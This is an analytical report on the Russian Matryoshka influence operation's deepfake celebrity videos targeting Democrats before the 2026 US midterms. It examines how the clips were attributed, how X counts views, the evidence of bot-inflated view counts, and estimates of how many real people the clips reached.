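# Inflated view counts and real audience in the Matryoshka campaign before the 2026 US midterms

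## The Matryoshka operation and its midterm videos

Matryoshka is a Russian influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. Since 2023, its operators have made short videos that imitate reports by real news organisations and posted them from networks of fake accounts, chiefly on the social media platform X. In September and October 2026, the operation targeted the American midterm elections of November 3, when voters would choose the House of Representatives and part of the Senate. In the clips, actors and musicians seemed to denounce the Democratic Party under the logo of CNN and later, it appears, of other outlets. The statements were fabricated, and bots had driven up the posts' view counts. Gordon (2026) called both the stories and the views false in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, an article for the Kyiv newsletter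 The Counteroffensive.

It is hard to judge what an operation gains from faked views without knowing what it posted and how confidently those posts can be attributed to it.

### Three names and a record of elections

Researchers use three names for the operation. Antibot4Navalny (also called Bot Blocker), an anonymous group of analysts that tracks pro-Russian bots, named it "Matryoshka" after the Russian nesting doll. The bots hide behind one another, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), and the fakes spread in layers across several platforms, which makes their source hard to find. Check First, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London nonprofit, call it "Operation Overload" in their reports. Microsoft calls it "Storm-1679".

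The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, treats the three names as one operation in *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). Gilbert is a little more careful about Microsoft's label in the WIRED article *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, describing other researchers only as "tying" the campaign to it. Each team presumably began with its own collection of accounts and posts, so the names may cover slightly different material.

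The first of the names became public in January 2024, when the news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny published joint findings on an "anti-Ukrainian disinformation campaign", according to Recorded Future (2024), a company that sells intelligence on digital threats. Ukraine has remained the main target. Gilbert reports that Check First and Reset Tech counted 230 distinct pictures, videos, QR codes and fake websites between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, a rise from about 19 items a month to about 65. The researchers attribute the growth to free online consumer AI tools.

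The operation regularly targets elections, though not all of them. It probably targeted the 2024 US presidential election. On November 4 and 5, the last two days of the race, X accounts with no posting history posted videos alleging rigged votes, destroyed ballots and dead voters. The videos bore the FBI's logo or copied the on-screen graphics of CBS and MSNBC, and one was narrated in a stiff, machine-like voice. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Investigation* found that these posts closely resembled earlier ones from Operation Overload.

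In 2025, ISD saw an aggressive run of false claims before Germany's federal election in February, then very little about the elections in Poland and Romania that spring. But more than a quarter of the posts it collected from April to June were about Moldova, which had a parliamentary election coming in September, and many of them attacked the country's pro-Western president, Maia Sandu.

By the summer of 2026 the operators were targeting France, where Gabriel Attal was a candidate in the 2027 presidential election. Sweden's parliamentary election and a group of German elections followed in September. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026), a newsletter essay by a commentator who follows Russian operations, reports that much of the fake material in the German campaign was in English. According to the essay, the operators pushed it at pro-Trump accounts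 in the United States, some of which shared it with large followings. If Lautman is right, the operation was already looking for American accounts to spread its material before it turned to the midterms.

### The midterm clips in order

The earliest posts with a firm date are from September 11. Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, details of sixteen videos that appeared on X on September 11 and 12, in at least eight posts of two videos each. The Insider published the story in Russian on September 12, as *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), and in English two days later.

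Some clips may have appeared slightly before September 11. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) dates the first reports to early September, and its examples include Robert De Niro and Cher, who are not on The Insider's partial list of names. The American cable channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, also reported on the campaign, and a hostile reply to its report, Greenfield's *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate* (2026) in the conservative FrontPage Magazine, was already circulating in the early hours of September 12. If the first clip had gone up only on September 11, MS NOW would have had to investigate and publish, and Greenfield to reply, within about a day. That is possible, but a start some days earlier looks likelier.

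All sixteen videos carried CNN's logo and the hashtags #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Julia Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker were the most famous celebrities featured. Most of the others, such as Ed Begley Jr. and Melora Hardin, are much less famous, which Greenfield found odd. The scripts were nearly identical. A celebrity claims to have learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that they can no longer vote for them, makes a few accusations (crimes against children, corruption, support for Ukraine's government), and asks viewers to share the clip and withhold their votes.

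Early coverage disagreed about whether the actors in the videos told people to vote Republican. According to MS NOW's headline, as Greenfield quotes it, they did, but Greenfield answered that none of the videos seemed to do so. The Insider's description supports Greenfield, because the clips it describes asked people not to vote for Democrats, which they could do by staying at home.

Some clips targeted individual candidates. The Insider describes one that falsely claimed Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, had called for admitting millions more immigrants for the sake of cheap groceries. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, another commentator's newsletter, also lists Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, as targets. Shalev also reported on September 17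 that fake clips were circulating in which Brandy Zadrozny, the MS NOW reporter who had exposed the campaign, appeared to retract her own work.

Later in September the borrowed logos multiplied. The American fact-checking site Lead Stories published three relevant checks in two days:

- On September 23, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) dealt with a video that bore the Washington Post's name and falsely claimed that the singer Billie Eilish had received $120 million from the Democratic Party.
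- The same day, Lead Stories established that ABC, CNN and CBS had not reported criticism of the Democrats by three rock musicians, Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic and Damon Albarn.
- On September 24, Lead Stories took up fake New York Times videos in which the actors Alyssa Milano, Sean Astin and Rachael Harris seemed to endorse the slogan "All Democrats Are Criminals".

Fact-checkers at APA, Austria's national news agency, also warned German-speaking readers about similar clips. *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms* (2026) describes AI-altered videos in which celebrities seemed to give voting advice. At the end of October, Gordon was still describing clips with the logos of the New York Times and ABC News. Some used the same hashtag, and a recurring story was that stars took money to support the Democrats.

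These checks show that the news reports were fakes, but not that Matryoshka made every one of them. The slogan, logos and timing fit the operation, and the Eilish story matches the theme Gordon describes. However, anyone can copy a hashtag, and such resemblances are weaker evidence than a link to a known account.

### How a clip is made

The Parker video shows how the operators make their clips. They started with real footage of the actor looking into a camera and replaced her speech with a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that an AI system generates to sound like a particular person. They then added CNN's logo, the hashtag and the request to share.

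A fake made from real footage is harder to spot than a wholly generated video because the face, lighting and small movements are genuine. The remaining clue is a mismatch between the lips and the words, which is easy to miss on a phone screen.

An older case shows where such footage can come from. In February 2025 the operation posted a video in which Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, appeared to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Gilbert reports that the images came from a video on the university's YouTube channel in which Bourdon talked about a social science prize. The operators needed only a few moments of a person speaking to a camera and enough of that person's voice to imitate, which are available for almost any public figure. ISD had already described the operation's use of manipulated audio to impersonate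 experts in the first quarter of 2025, so the celebrity clips applied an existing technique to better-known people.

The Eilish video was a variation that added forged captions in the Washington Post's name to genuine Vanity Fair footage. Captions are easier to produce than a cloned voice and leave fewer audible signs of forgery.

The logo matters because the accounts have little credibility of their own. A seed account, which publishes the original fake post, may be brand new; those that DFRLab examined in 2024 had never posted before. Few people would believe an accusation from a stranger with an empty profile. With a broadcaster's logo, the same accusation looks like a news clip and, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), like something worth forwarding to a friend.

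Novaknown takes its figures from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard counted at least 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. Of these, 82 used the name of Euronews, more than any other outlet. The count covers Matryoshka and two other Kremlin-linked campaigns. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* says in its headline that the tactic grew 850 percent in a year. ISD provides a better figure for Matryoshka alone. In the second quarter of 2025, 70 percent of the operation's posts on X were attempts to impersonate media organisations, up from 50 percent in the previous quarter. The share of content in English rose from 69 to 96 percent over the same period. ISD took both changes as signs that the operation was trying to make production faster and simpler.

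The request to share was standard by September 2026. Days before the American clips appeared, the operators released a batch of videos about a German-Ukrainian plan to build 5,000 drones, in the style of the Financial Times, The Economist and others. Lautman writes that each video urged viewers to pass it to family and friends "by any means". A seed account with no history can hardly spread a clip by itself, so it depends on people who choose to share it or on amplifier accounts, which add likes, reposts or views to somebody else's post.

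Aleksandra Atanasova, the lead open-source researcher at Reset Tech, told WIRED that Matryoshka's operators did not seem to have custom AI tools and relied on publicly available voice and image generators.

### Who made the clips, and how good the evidence is

Cheap tools make it harder to tell from the videos themselves who made them. Greenfield used this to argue that the clips could just as easily have come from a teenager's gaming computer as from Russia. That is a fair point about the videos taken alone, since a hobbyist could also clone Julia Roberts's voice and add a CNN logo.

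The attribution rests mainly on the accounts that posted the videos. Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider links to the original posts and confirmed that the accounts behind them belonged to the Matryoshka network. The Insider withheld the links to avoid spreading the videos, which is defensible but means that readers cannot repeat the check and have to trust an anonymous group. In the group's favour, AFP worked with it in 2024, and several research organisations have since studied the same operation, using their own names for it. Shalev reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, a specialist in Russian influence operations, also examined the midterm campaign.

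ISD says it assigns accounts to the operation based on when they were created, whether their videos use AI voiceovers and stolen logos, whether their images contain QR codes or puzzle pieces, and whether they have contact with suspected bot networks. Any one of these signs could be a coincidence, but the analysts express high confidence based on the combination of signs across some 300 accounts on three platforms.

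The accounts that repost a video are a poorer guide to who made it. DFRLab found that the accounts that reposted fake videos on the eve of the 2024 election belonged to a bot network that mostly promoted cryptocurrency schemes. The network had also pushed pro-Chinese material and reposted Chinese-language advertisements for artificial amplification services. DFRLab suggested that Russian and Chinese operators had possibly cooperated, but saw no evidence that their governments had coordinated this. Since the network advertised amplification services, it may simply have been hired to repost the videos.

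Sources differ in how firmly they tie the operation to the Russian state. DFRLab wrote that the 2024 videos were "consistent with" a Russian campaign and that the content "appears to be Russian in origin". ISD calls the operation "Russian-aligned", which leaves open who directs it. MS NOW, as quoted by Greenfield, went further and called it "Kremlin-backed". Recorded Future judged that the operation likely has organisational or operational similarities with Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. *Stormkiller*, by the research company Alethea, links a related network from 2024, with moderate confidence, to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that also appears in a US Justice Department affidavit of September 2024.

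The evidence linking individual clips to the operation is weaker than the evidence linking the operation to Russia. Groups using different methods have good evidence that the operation as a whole is Russian, or at least works in Russia's interest. The case for the sixteen CNN clips depends on Antibot4Navalny's match of the accounts. For many of the later clips under other logos, the public evidence is largely resemblance.

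The public account of a classified US intelligence assessment does not close the gap. On October 21, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, told reporters about the assessment, which covered foreign influence on the election. According to *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, they described the same kind of online campaign against Democrats that US agencies had tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Himes called it "the same old, same old" and would not give details, because they were classified.

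Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, adds that Russia was trying to erode confidence in the vote. The article also reports that both lawmakers hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been and knew of no country trying to break into election systems or alter votes. Politico reports that the assessment describes Russian use of AI tools, and Meduza and InternetUA's *Росія намагається вплинути на розстановку сил серед прихильників України* (2026) repeat Politico's account.

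Neither lawmaker names Matryoshka, the hashtag or any of the clips in these accounts. Warner mentioned fake AI-made advertisements against Talarico and Ossoff, but he cited news reports for them, and according to InternetUA the lawmakers named no candidates as targets of the operation. Meduza's headline says US intelligence blamed Russia for the celebrity deepfakes, but the article reports the lawmakers' remarks separately from Antibot4Navalny's attribution. The assessment, as the lawmakers described it, makes a Russian campaign against Democrats in 2026 more credible but does not establish who made any particular video.

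Both men are Democrats describing attacks on Democrats, so their claims call for some caution. InternetUA reports that a spokesperson for Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House committee, accused them of disclosing classified details and paying too little attention to China. Neither complaint disputes what they said about Russia. The Russian embassy did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. Moscow has denied meddling in earlier American elections.

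### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is a separate Russian operation that also targeted Democratic candidates in 2026. It specialises in staged videos and in websites that pose as local American news outlets (Michigan Public, 2024). PolitiFact reports that Clemson researchers connect it to a foundation with ties to the Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind Russia's social media interference in 2016. Meduza reports a link to Russian military intelligence.

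Coverage of the midterms often confused Matryoshka with Storm-1516. Gordon introduces the clips with the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals hashtag as the work of organisations "like Storm-1516", then a few paragraphs later attributes the accounts to Matryoshka. The operations are also harder to tell apart because both were reported to have targeted Talarico. Shalev reports that Matryoshka's clips named him in September, and on October 20 a different set of fake videos baselessly accused him of sexual assault. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson attributed those videos to Storm-1516, according to NBC News reporting relayed by Meduza. An Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (October 28, 2026), covers videos that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates, and the "likely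 from Russia" in its title could fit either operation.

Confusing Matryoshka with Storm-1516 also affects view counts. One of the October posts about Talarico showed more than 1.3 million views, but it came from Storm-1516, so the figure does not measure how Matryoshka's clips performed.

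## How views on X are counted and how these were inflated

Matryoshka's own midterm clips showed view counts in the tens of thousands and sometimes the hundreds of thousands. X's definition of a view is much looser than one person watching a video, though a reader who sees "200K" under a clip will probably assume that about 200,000 people watched it.

### What raises the counter

According to X's help page *About view counts*, a post's count goes up whenever someone with a logged-in account views it, whether or not that person follows the author. The view can come from the home feed, search results or a profile. Authors' views of their own posts also count, and repeat views can too. In X's example, a person who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone adds two views. Views of a post embedded in another website do not count, so people who read a news article that embeds a fake clip do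 not add to the clip's count.

The help page does not define what counts as "viewing" a post, but X's documentation for software developers defines "impressions" as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, including repeats. Neither page sets a minimum time, so a post that someone scrolls past presumably counts as much as one they stop to read.

Videos have a second counter with a stricter rule. According to X's *Media Studio Analytics*, a page for publishers, a video view requires at least two seconds of watching with at least half of the player visible, and again only logged-in users count. Viewers do not have to press play, since X's *Understanding recent changes to Engagement API metrics*, an older notice to developers, includes videos that start automatically in media views. X also pools a video's views across posts, so the figure under one post can include people who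 saw the video in another. Researchers usually quote Matryoshka's numbers post by post, which suggests that they are using the post counter. For the midterm posts that carried two clips each, that counter cannot show which clip anyone looked at.

Neither counter shows whether anyone watched to the end, though X does collect that information. Its developer documentation describes a count of unique users who played through each stage of a video, and Media Studio offers completion rates, average watch time and the countries where viewers were. X gives these figures only to the account that owns the video, so Matryoshka's operators may know more about their real audience than any outside researcher does, if their accounts have access to these tools and they use them.

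Suppose a voter in Georgia sees a fake CNN clip on a phone and later on a laptop. The voter watches three seconds each time and does not like, reply to or repost it. The post gains two views from one unique viewer, with no completed watch and no engagement. A bot that loads the post twice can also add two views without anyone seeing the clip.

Counting repeat views also makes views easier to fake than likes. An account can like a post only once but view it many times, and X's help page lists no limit on how many of those views count. Faking 100,000 views might therefore take far fewer than the 100,000 accounts needed to fake as many likes.

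### Seed accounts and amplifier accounts

Matryoshka uses separate sets of seed and amplifier accounts, as Saman Nazari of the group Alliance4Europe and Julia Smirnova of CeMAS, a Berlin research centre, explained in August 2026 in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*. They were writing after the operation had published at least six fake videos about the Swedish election in one day. A seed account posts the video with a one-sentence summary of the false claim and a string of tagged news organisations, and the amplifiers then add likes, reposts and views. Many of the accounts publish or boost a single item and then go dormant.

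The operators lose little when X suspends an account they have used once and abandoned. But such an account has no following, which makes high view counts hard to explain. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), an ISD study of the operation's posts about Germany's September elections, describes a profile with two followers whose only post had 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments. Two followers can account for only a tiny part of those views, so nearly all of them must have come some other way.

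The amplifier accounts leave clearer traces, because likes and reposts are public. In its 2025 study of the operation, ISD described what appeared to be two separate bot networks on X. One made all its reposts of a post within the same minute, while the other made one repost a minute over several hours. People who share a clip independently do not space their reposts a minute apart. On TikTok, some of the operation's accounts had more likes than views, in one case nearly ten times as many, which suggests that somebody added the likes separately.

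Posts had far fewer views per like in 2024. When DFRLab examined the fake election-fraud videos of that November, none had reached 7,000 views, but one post already had 291 likes and no replies or reposts. That is at least one like for every 24 views, compared with one for every 272 on the German post. Individual posts are weak evidence of a trend, and the videos were at most two days old when DFRLab examined them. Still, the highest view count in its set was far below the lowest that researchers reported for the first midterm posts. Whoever boosted the later posts had either found a way to add views in bulk or decided that views were worth adding.

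### The surge and the stop

Those first midterm figures come from Antibot4Navalny, as reported by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Російські кремлеботи почали кампанію перед виборами у США* (2026). On September 10, a day before the earliest posts that The Insider describes, the group found four posts on X containing ten videos. The posts had between 44,000 and 62,000 views, but the group warned that the network inflates its figures. Similar clips also appeared on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, where the group saw no artificial boosting and the posts got at most one like or save each.

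The contrast with Bluesky suggests that views on X were inflated but does not prove it. Bluesky has fewer users, and Nazari and Smirnova report that it generally removes Matryoshka's posts before many people can see them. A post that was genuinely popular on X could therefore also have received little attention on Bluesky.

The fullest description of the midterm pattern comes second-hand from Meduza, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. It says a clip may get up to 200,000 views within an hour and then no more, with hardly any likes or reposts. Meduza does not say how many posts this description is based on or how long anyone tracked the view counts.

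First-hand measurements from the operation's European campaigns support parts of this account:

- Maristany de las Casas published two screenshots of one German-election post, with nine views right after publication and 114,600 a few minutes later.
- Using Brandwatch, a tool for tracking social media, ISD analysts found that all the likes on one post had arrived in a single spike within an hour of publication.
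- The Swedish posts that Nazari and Smirnova examined had between 133,000 and 211,000 views, and between 263 and 397 reposts.
- DW's *Fact check: Russian disinformation targets German elections* (2026) reports tens of thousands of views on many posts, sometimes more than 100,000, with few comments or shares.

The evidence is therefore good for the surge but thinner for a complete stop. ISD tracked likes over time, and the other European figures are totals, which don't show when engagement changed. For views, the only evidence of a stop is Bloomberg's observation, as reported by Meduza.

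A post that gains 200,000 views in an hour and then none averages about 3,300 views a minute during that hour. The peak rate is probably higher. If "a few minutes" in the German case means ten, that post gained more than 11,000 views a minute.

"None" is also approximate. X abbreviates large numbers, so a counter that reads 114.6K does not change until roughly another hundred views have arrived. Researchers who open a post while logged in also add to its count. A counter that seems to have stopped could therefore still be gaining a few dozen views from researchers, though this is negligible compared with 3,300 a minute.

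### How a popular post gains views

It would be normal for the views to slow down after an hour, because attention on X fades quickly. X, then called Twitter, began to show view counts on every new post in December 2022, and a few weeks later a team at the Technical University of Munich used them to measure how quickly attention to a post fades.

For *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan collected about 22,000 posts on one day in January and read each post's view counter 99 times over roughly half an hour. They followed a second set of about 5,000 posts for eleven hours and checked the counts again after a day. On average, views came fastest 72 seconds after publication. The median post took 79.5 minutes to collect half of its first day's views, and fewer than 4 percent of posts took more than eleven hours.

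For many posts, new views arrived at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, so the running total followed a logarithmic curve. This can be written as V(t) = c · ln(1 + t/τ), where V is the number of views after t minutes, c sets the height of the curve and τ sets how soon it begins to flatten. A curve that reaches half of its 24-hour total at 79.5 minutes has a τ of about 4.9 minutes. A post on that curve with 200,000 views after one hour would gain about 51,000 in the second hour and about 3,300 in the twenty-fourth, for a 24-hour total of around 440,000.

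This estimate extrapolates far beyond most of the data. Only about 0.5 percent of the posts in the half-hour sample had more than 1,000 views by the end, and the most popular had 43,870. The curve for a post with 200,000 views could look different, and X's feed may well work differently in 2026. But the gap between the expected 51,000 views in the second hour and almost none is so large that the stop would still look strange even if the curve were badly wrong.

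A more serious objection is that some ordinary posts also flatten early. Pfeffer and colleagues found a second type of curve, in which a post quickly collects nearly all the views it will ever get. They assume that such posts stay within a small part of the network and get few or no reposts. An early plateau therefore doesn't prove fraud. Running out of people to reach could explain the plateau if the user has sixty friends on the platform, but not if a new account with two followers gets 200,000 views, because that account has no closed circle of that size.

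After the first day, however, posts often stop gaining views. Nearly a third of the posts that had any views in their first 24 hours gained none in the next 48. A stopped counter on a Matryoshka post is therefore good evidence of inflation in the second hour but very weak evidence on the third day.

Views of YouTube videos fade more slowly still. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) tracked videos on controversial topics for 120 days and found that daily views rarely fell to zero, even near the end, while tweets about the same videos tapered off much sooner. The tweets are the closer comparison for a clip on X, so the YouTube result shows only that a video with a real audience can keep getting views for months.

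### Other explanations

Maristany de las Casas says the signs of inflation work best as indicators when combined. Meduza's account includes two, the sudden stop and the missing likes, and each can have an innocent explanation.

The missing likes are the weaker evidence of the two. Most people who see a post do not react to it, and none of the studies of Matryoshka gives a normal ratio of likes to views for comparison. Repost counts can also fall later. ISD noted that one post from 2025 had few reposts left because X had removed many of the apparent bots that once boosted it. View counts do not seem to fall in the same way, since no post in the Munich data had fewer views after three days than after one. A post can therefore have many views and few reposts partly because X removed the reposts but left the views in place. That would not make the views genuine, but the ratio may exaggerate how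 much more the views were boosted than the reposts.

The lack of comments is harder to explain if the views were real. If one in 10,000 viewers replied, a post with 110,200 real views, the count shown on the German post, would get about eleven replies on average. The chance of getting none would be around one in 60,000, assuming that viewers decide independently. If only one in 100,000 replied, that chance would rise to about one in three. Nobody has measured the reply rate for these posts, though one in 100,000 seems very low for lurid accusations against politicians. X also lets authors restrict who may reply, and Maristany de las Casas does not mention whether this account had done so.

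X's recommendation system is very unlikely to have been the main cause of the surge. It can show a post to people who do not follow the author, so it might have pushed a clip into a great many feeds and dropped it an hour later. This would explain how an account with two followers got so many views and why they fell off sharply. It does not explain a complete stop very well, because some people who had seen the clip would have shared it, and others would have found it through search. The stop alone does not rule out a burst of recommendation, but the likes and comments were missing too. Recommendation would therefore require a large number of real viewers who hardly ever reacted, on one post after another, from accounts with almost no history.

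Autoplay can produce video views from people who never meant to watch, which could explain a high video count with few likes. It does not raise the post's own view count, which goes up when the post appears on a screen, whether or not the video plays. Feeds also do not stop playing videos automatically after an hour, so autoplay does not explain why the views stopped suddenly, unless the post also disappeared from people's feeds.

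X might instead have frozen the counter, through a fault or on purpose. That would explain why the views stopped, but not where the first 200,000 came from. If only the view display had frozen, likes should have kept arriving, but on the German post that ISD tracked they also stopped within the hour. It seems more likely that X restricted the posts or the accounts boosting them. Nazari and Smirnova report that X appears to restrict parts of the networks that repost Matryoshka's material while often leaving the seed accounts alone. If X did restrict the posts or accounts here, the views would have stopped when it intervened, and without X's records an outsider could not easily distinguish this from bots finishing their work.

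Paid promotion is the hardest alternative to exclude. Neither the sudden stop nor the missing likes can rule it out, because an advertising campaign can start abruptly and end when the budget runs out, and people rarely like or share advertisements. X shows view counts on promoted posts, but according to its developer documentation, only the post's owner can get the split between organic and promoted views, and only for posts from the last 30 days. The distinction matters because promotion would mean that X had shown the clips to real people.

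There are reasons to doubt that paid promotion explains the views. The researchers who follow these posts most closely describe bots and do not mention advertisements. Promotion would not make a group of accounts repost a clip within the same minute. An advertiser also has to pay X, which creates a record that a covert operation would presumably want to avoid. This does not prove that the views came from bots, since an operator could promote a post and fake its likes at the same time. But bots alone are a more plausible explanation than bots combined with an undetected advertising campaign, because traces of the bots are already visible.

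X could settle the matter. Its Engagement API, a paid data service for businesses, can break down a post's views by hour for up to a year, but X releases that breakdown only with the permission of the account that owns the post. Outsiders could get part of the answer by recording the public counter at short intervals, as the Munich team did. No research group seems to have published such records for the midterm posts. They would show when the views stopped, but not who or what produced them.

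### Who ran the view bots

Nobody has shown publicly whether Matryoshka's operators ran the view bots themselves or bought the views from someone else. The most direct statement is in Check First's *Operation Overload*, which summarizes the company's third report with Reset Tech and refers to "hired amplification networks on X". The summary covers the period from September 2024, well before the midterm campaign. It does not give evidence that the networks were hired or distinguish views from likes and reposts.

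The cryptocurrency-promoting bot network that DFRLab found in 2024 is consistent with a hired service, and it probably belonged to someone other than Matryoshka's operators. But its accounts liked and reposted videos with fewer than 7,000 views, and the hundreds of thousands of views in 2026 may not have come from the same supplier.

Views are much harder to trace to their source than likes. Researchers can identify an account that reposts a video and read its other posts to see what else it promotes, but an account that only views the video leaves no public trace. The research groups can therefore say a good deal about the visible amplifier accounts but almost nothing about any that only loaded the page.

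There was certainly a market for purchased engagement. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga tests how well platforms cope with it, most recently in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). A view counter that shoots up and then stops would fit a seller completing an order, but it would fit equally well with the operators' own bots being set to stop at a certain number. The totals do not show which it was either. They range from 44,000 on one of the first midterm posts to 211,000 on a Swedish one, so if the operators were buying views, they were not buying the same number each time.

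The distinction between running bots and buying views may also be less clear than it sounds. Smirnova told DW that the campaign was very probably Russian and likely carried out for the state, and that private companies with expertise in digital marketing and political influence typically do such work. Such a company could own bots, rent them or pass the job to another firm, and its client might not know or care which. Nazari and Smirnova write that the people behind Matryoshka remain unidentified.

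## How many real people the videos reached

Inflated view counts hide how many real people saw a post. Nobody outside X has published a measurement of that number for any of the midterm clips. Reporters and researchers have instead counted engagement and looked for signs that people outside the bot networks shared the clips. This evidence suggests that the September clips had a small audience, but any estimate of its size is a rough guess.

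### Dozens of interactions

The earliest engagement figure for the midterm clips comes from MS NOW. According to its report, as quoted by Greenfield, the campaign had not gone viral and its most popular posts drew "just dozens of interactions". Greenfield's reply was online by September 12, so the figure covers the first CNN-branded clips but not the later ones with newspaper logos. The quoted passage doesn't define "interactions", but the word usually means the total of likes, replies and reposts.

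Greenfield also wrote that, by MS NOW's own admission, nobody had seen the videos before, but dozens of interactions do not show that. A post with 40 interactions could have had thousands of viewers who did not interact, or almost no viewers if the 40 came from bots.

Engagement in the dozens, as on the American clips, is low even for Matryoshka. The German-election post from an account with two followers had 405 likes, and the Swedish posts had at least 263 reposts each. Bots probably supplied most of that engagement, so the gap may only mean that the amplifier accounts promoted the American clips less in those first days. It is not good evidence that Americans were less interested than Germans or Swedes.

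MS NOW may have looked at some of the four posts that Antibot4Navalny had found with 44,000 to 62,000 views. If so, 40 interactions on 44,000 views would be fewer than one per thousand views. The higher figure of up to 200,000 views in an hour comes from October reporting, apparently about other posts, so it can't be used with MS NOW's count to calculate an interaction rate.

An estimate that a few thousand X users really saw one of the posts is credited to the magazine Mother Jones, but it has no traceable source. A simple calculation can produce a number of that size, but only under certain assumptions.

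### From interactions to people

As an illustration, if a post has 40 interactions and 0.5 to 1 percent of its viewers react, it has 4,000 to 8,000 viewers. Forty is only one reading of "dozens", and nobody has checked the assumed rate for Matryoshka's posts.

The general formula for the number of real viewers is A = (E − F) / r, where E is the number of interactions on the post, F is the number of those interactions that came from bots, and r is the average number of interactions per real viewer. The first calculation sets F to zero.

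The assumed interaction rate affects the estimate more than anything else in the formula. The same 40 interactions imply 2,000 viewers at a rate of 2 percent and 40,000 at 0.1 percent. Chance matters much less. A post expected to get 40 interactions will usually get between 34 and 46, which moves the estimate by about 16 percent.

The rate could be higher, because a lurid accusation might provoke more reactions than an ordinary post, or lower, because people might hesitate to like a clip from a stranger with an empty profile. Dividing a post's interactions by its views would normally settle this, but that does not work when the views are fake.

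Fake likes inflate the estimate. If bots supplied 30 of the 40 interactions, the remaining ten imply only 1,000 to 2,000 viewers. If bots supplied all 40, the formula gives zero, but a few hundred people could still have seen the post without reacting. At a rate of 0.5 percent, a post with 600 real viewers would get no genuine reactions about one time in twenty.

The method can fail when an operator fakes likes and views together in plausible proportions. The German post's 405 likes would imply 40,500 to 81,000 viewers if genuine, not very far below the 110,200 views on its counter. But Maristany de las Casas presents the post as an example of inflated engagement.

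A post's figures also misstate its audience in smaller ways. One person who likes, reposts and replies to a clip adds three interactions, and a fact-checker who replies that the clip is fake adds one. The figures also leave out people who saw the clip because a friend sent it to them privately or because someone downloaded it and posted a copy.

With the illustrative rates, the first wave as a whole still had a modest audience. If the eight posts that The Insider described had 8,000 viewers each and nobody saw more than one, they would have reached 64,000 people. That estimate is generous, because MS NOW's figure described the most popular posts and the same people could easily have seen several. Not all the viewers were American voters, since X has users around the world. Some were presumably journalists, because Matryoshka's posts regularly tag news organisations.

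### One hit in 135

A small audience would fit the operation's record. For a study published in 2025, ISD examined 135 of the operation's posts. Oremus and Jiménez reported in the Washington Post that 134 of them largely failed to attract attention, with likes and reposts coming mostly from a network of bots. The most extravagant stories, about assassination plots and paedophilia, seem to have done no better than the rest.

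The exception was a fake E! News clip about the US Agency for International Development (USAID). It falsely claimed that USAID had paid Angelina Jolie, Sean Penn, Ben Stiller and other actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine and make President Volodymyr Zelensky more popular. On February 5, 2025, an anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers posted the clip on X. Elon Musk, who owns X and had 220 million followers, reposted it. Users of Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, added that E! News and Stiller had called the clip fake, but it stayed up and passed 4 million views.

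Musk's repost could easily have produced that count without bots, since four million is less than 2 percent of his following. The number of people is still unknown, because repeat views count and some of his followers are surely fake or inactive. But a large part of the audience was probably real, which nobody has shown for an ordinary Matryoshka post.

Before Musk saw the clip, pro-Russian influencers with real human followings had already spread it, according to Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher. It then reached a large conservative account, and then Musk. That path looks quite different from that of a clip that gets tens of thousands of views from bots and no replies.

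One success in 135 posts is a rate of 0.7 percent, but one success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each post had the same independent chance of succeeding, the data would fit a true chance anywhere from about one in 5,000 to one in 25. At a rate of one in 135, sixteen clips like those of September 11 and 12 would have about an 11 percent chance of producing at least one success.

Later measurements are similar to those for the 134 failures. ISD's report on the second quarter of 2025 found that the operation's posts on Bluesky averaged fewer than one like each, according to Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation "Matryoshka" is losing impact on social media*. Most of its TikTok accounts gained no followers or engagement. The operation remained active on Telegram, but its audience there was mainly Russian-speaking, so those posts reached few of the Western voters the videos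 supposedly addressed. The Bluesky average is probably a better guide to genuine interest than likes on X, though Bluesky's quick removals lower it.

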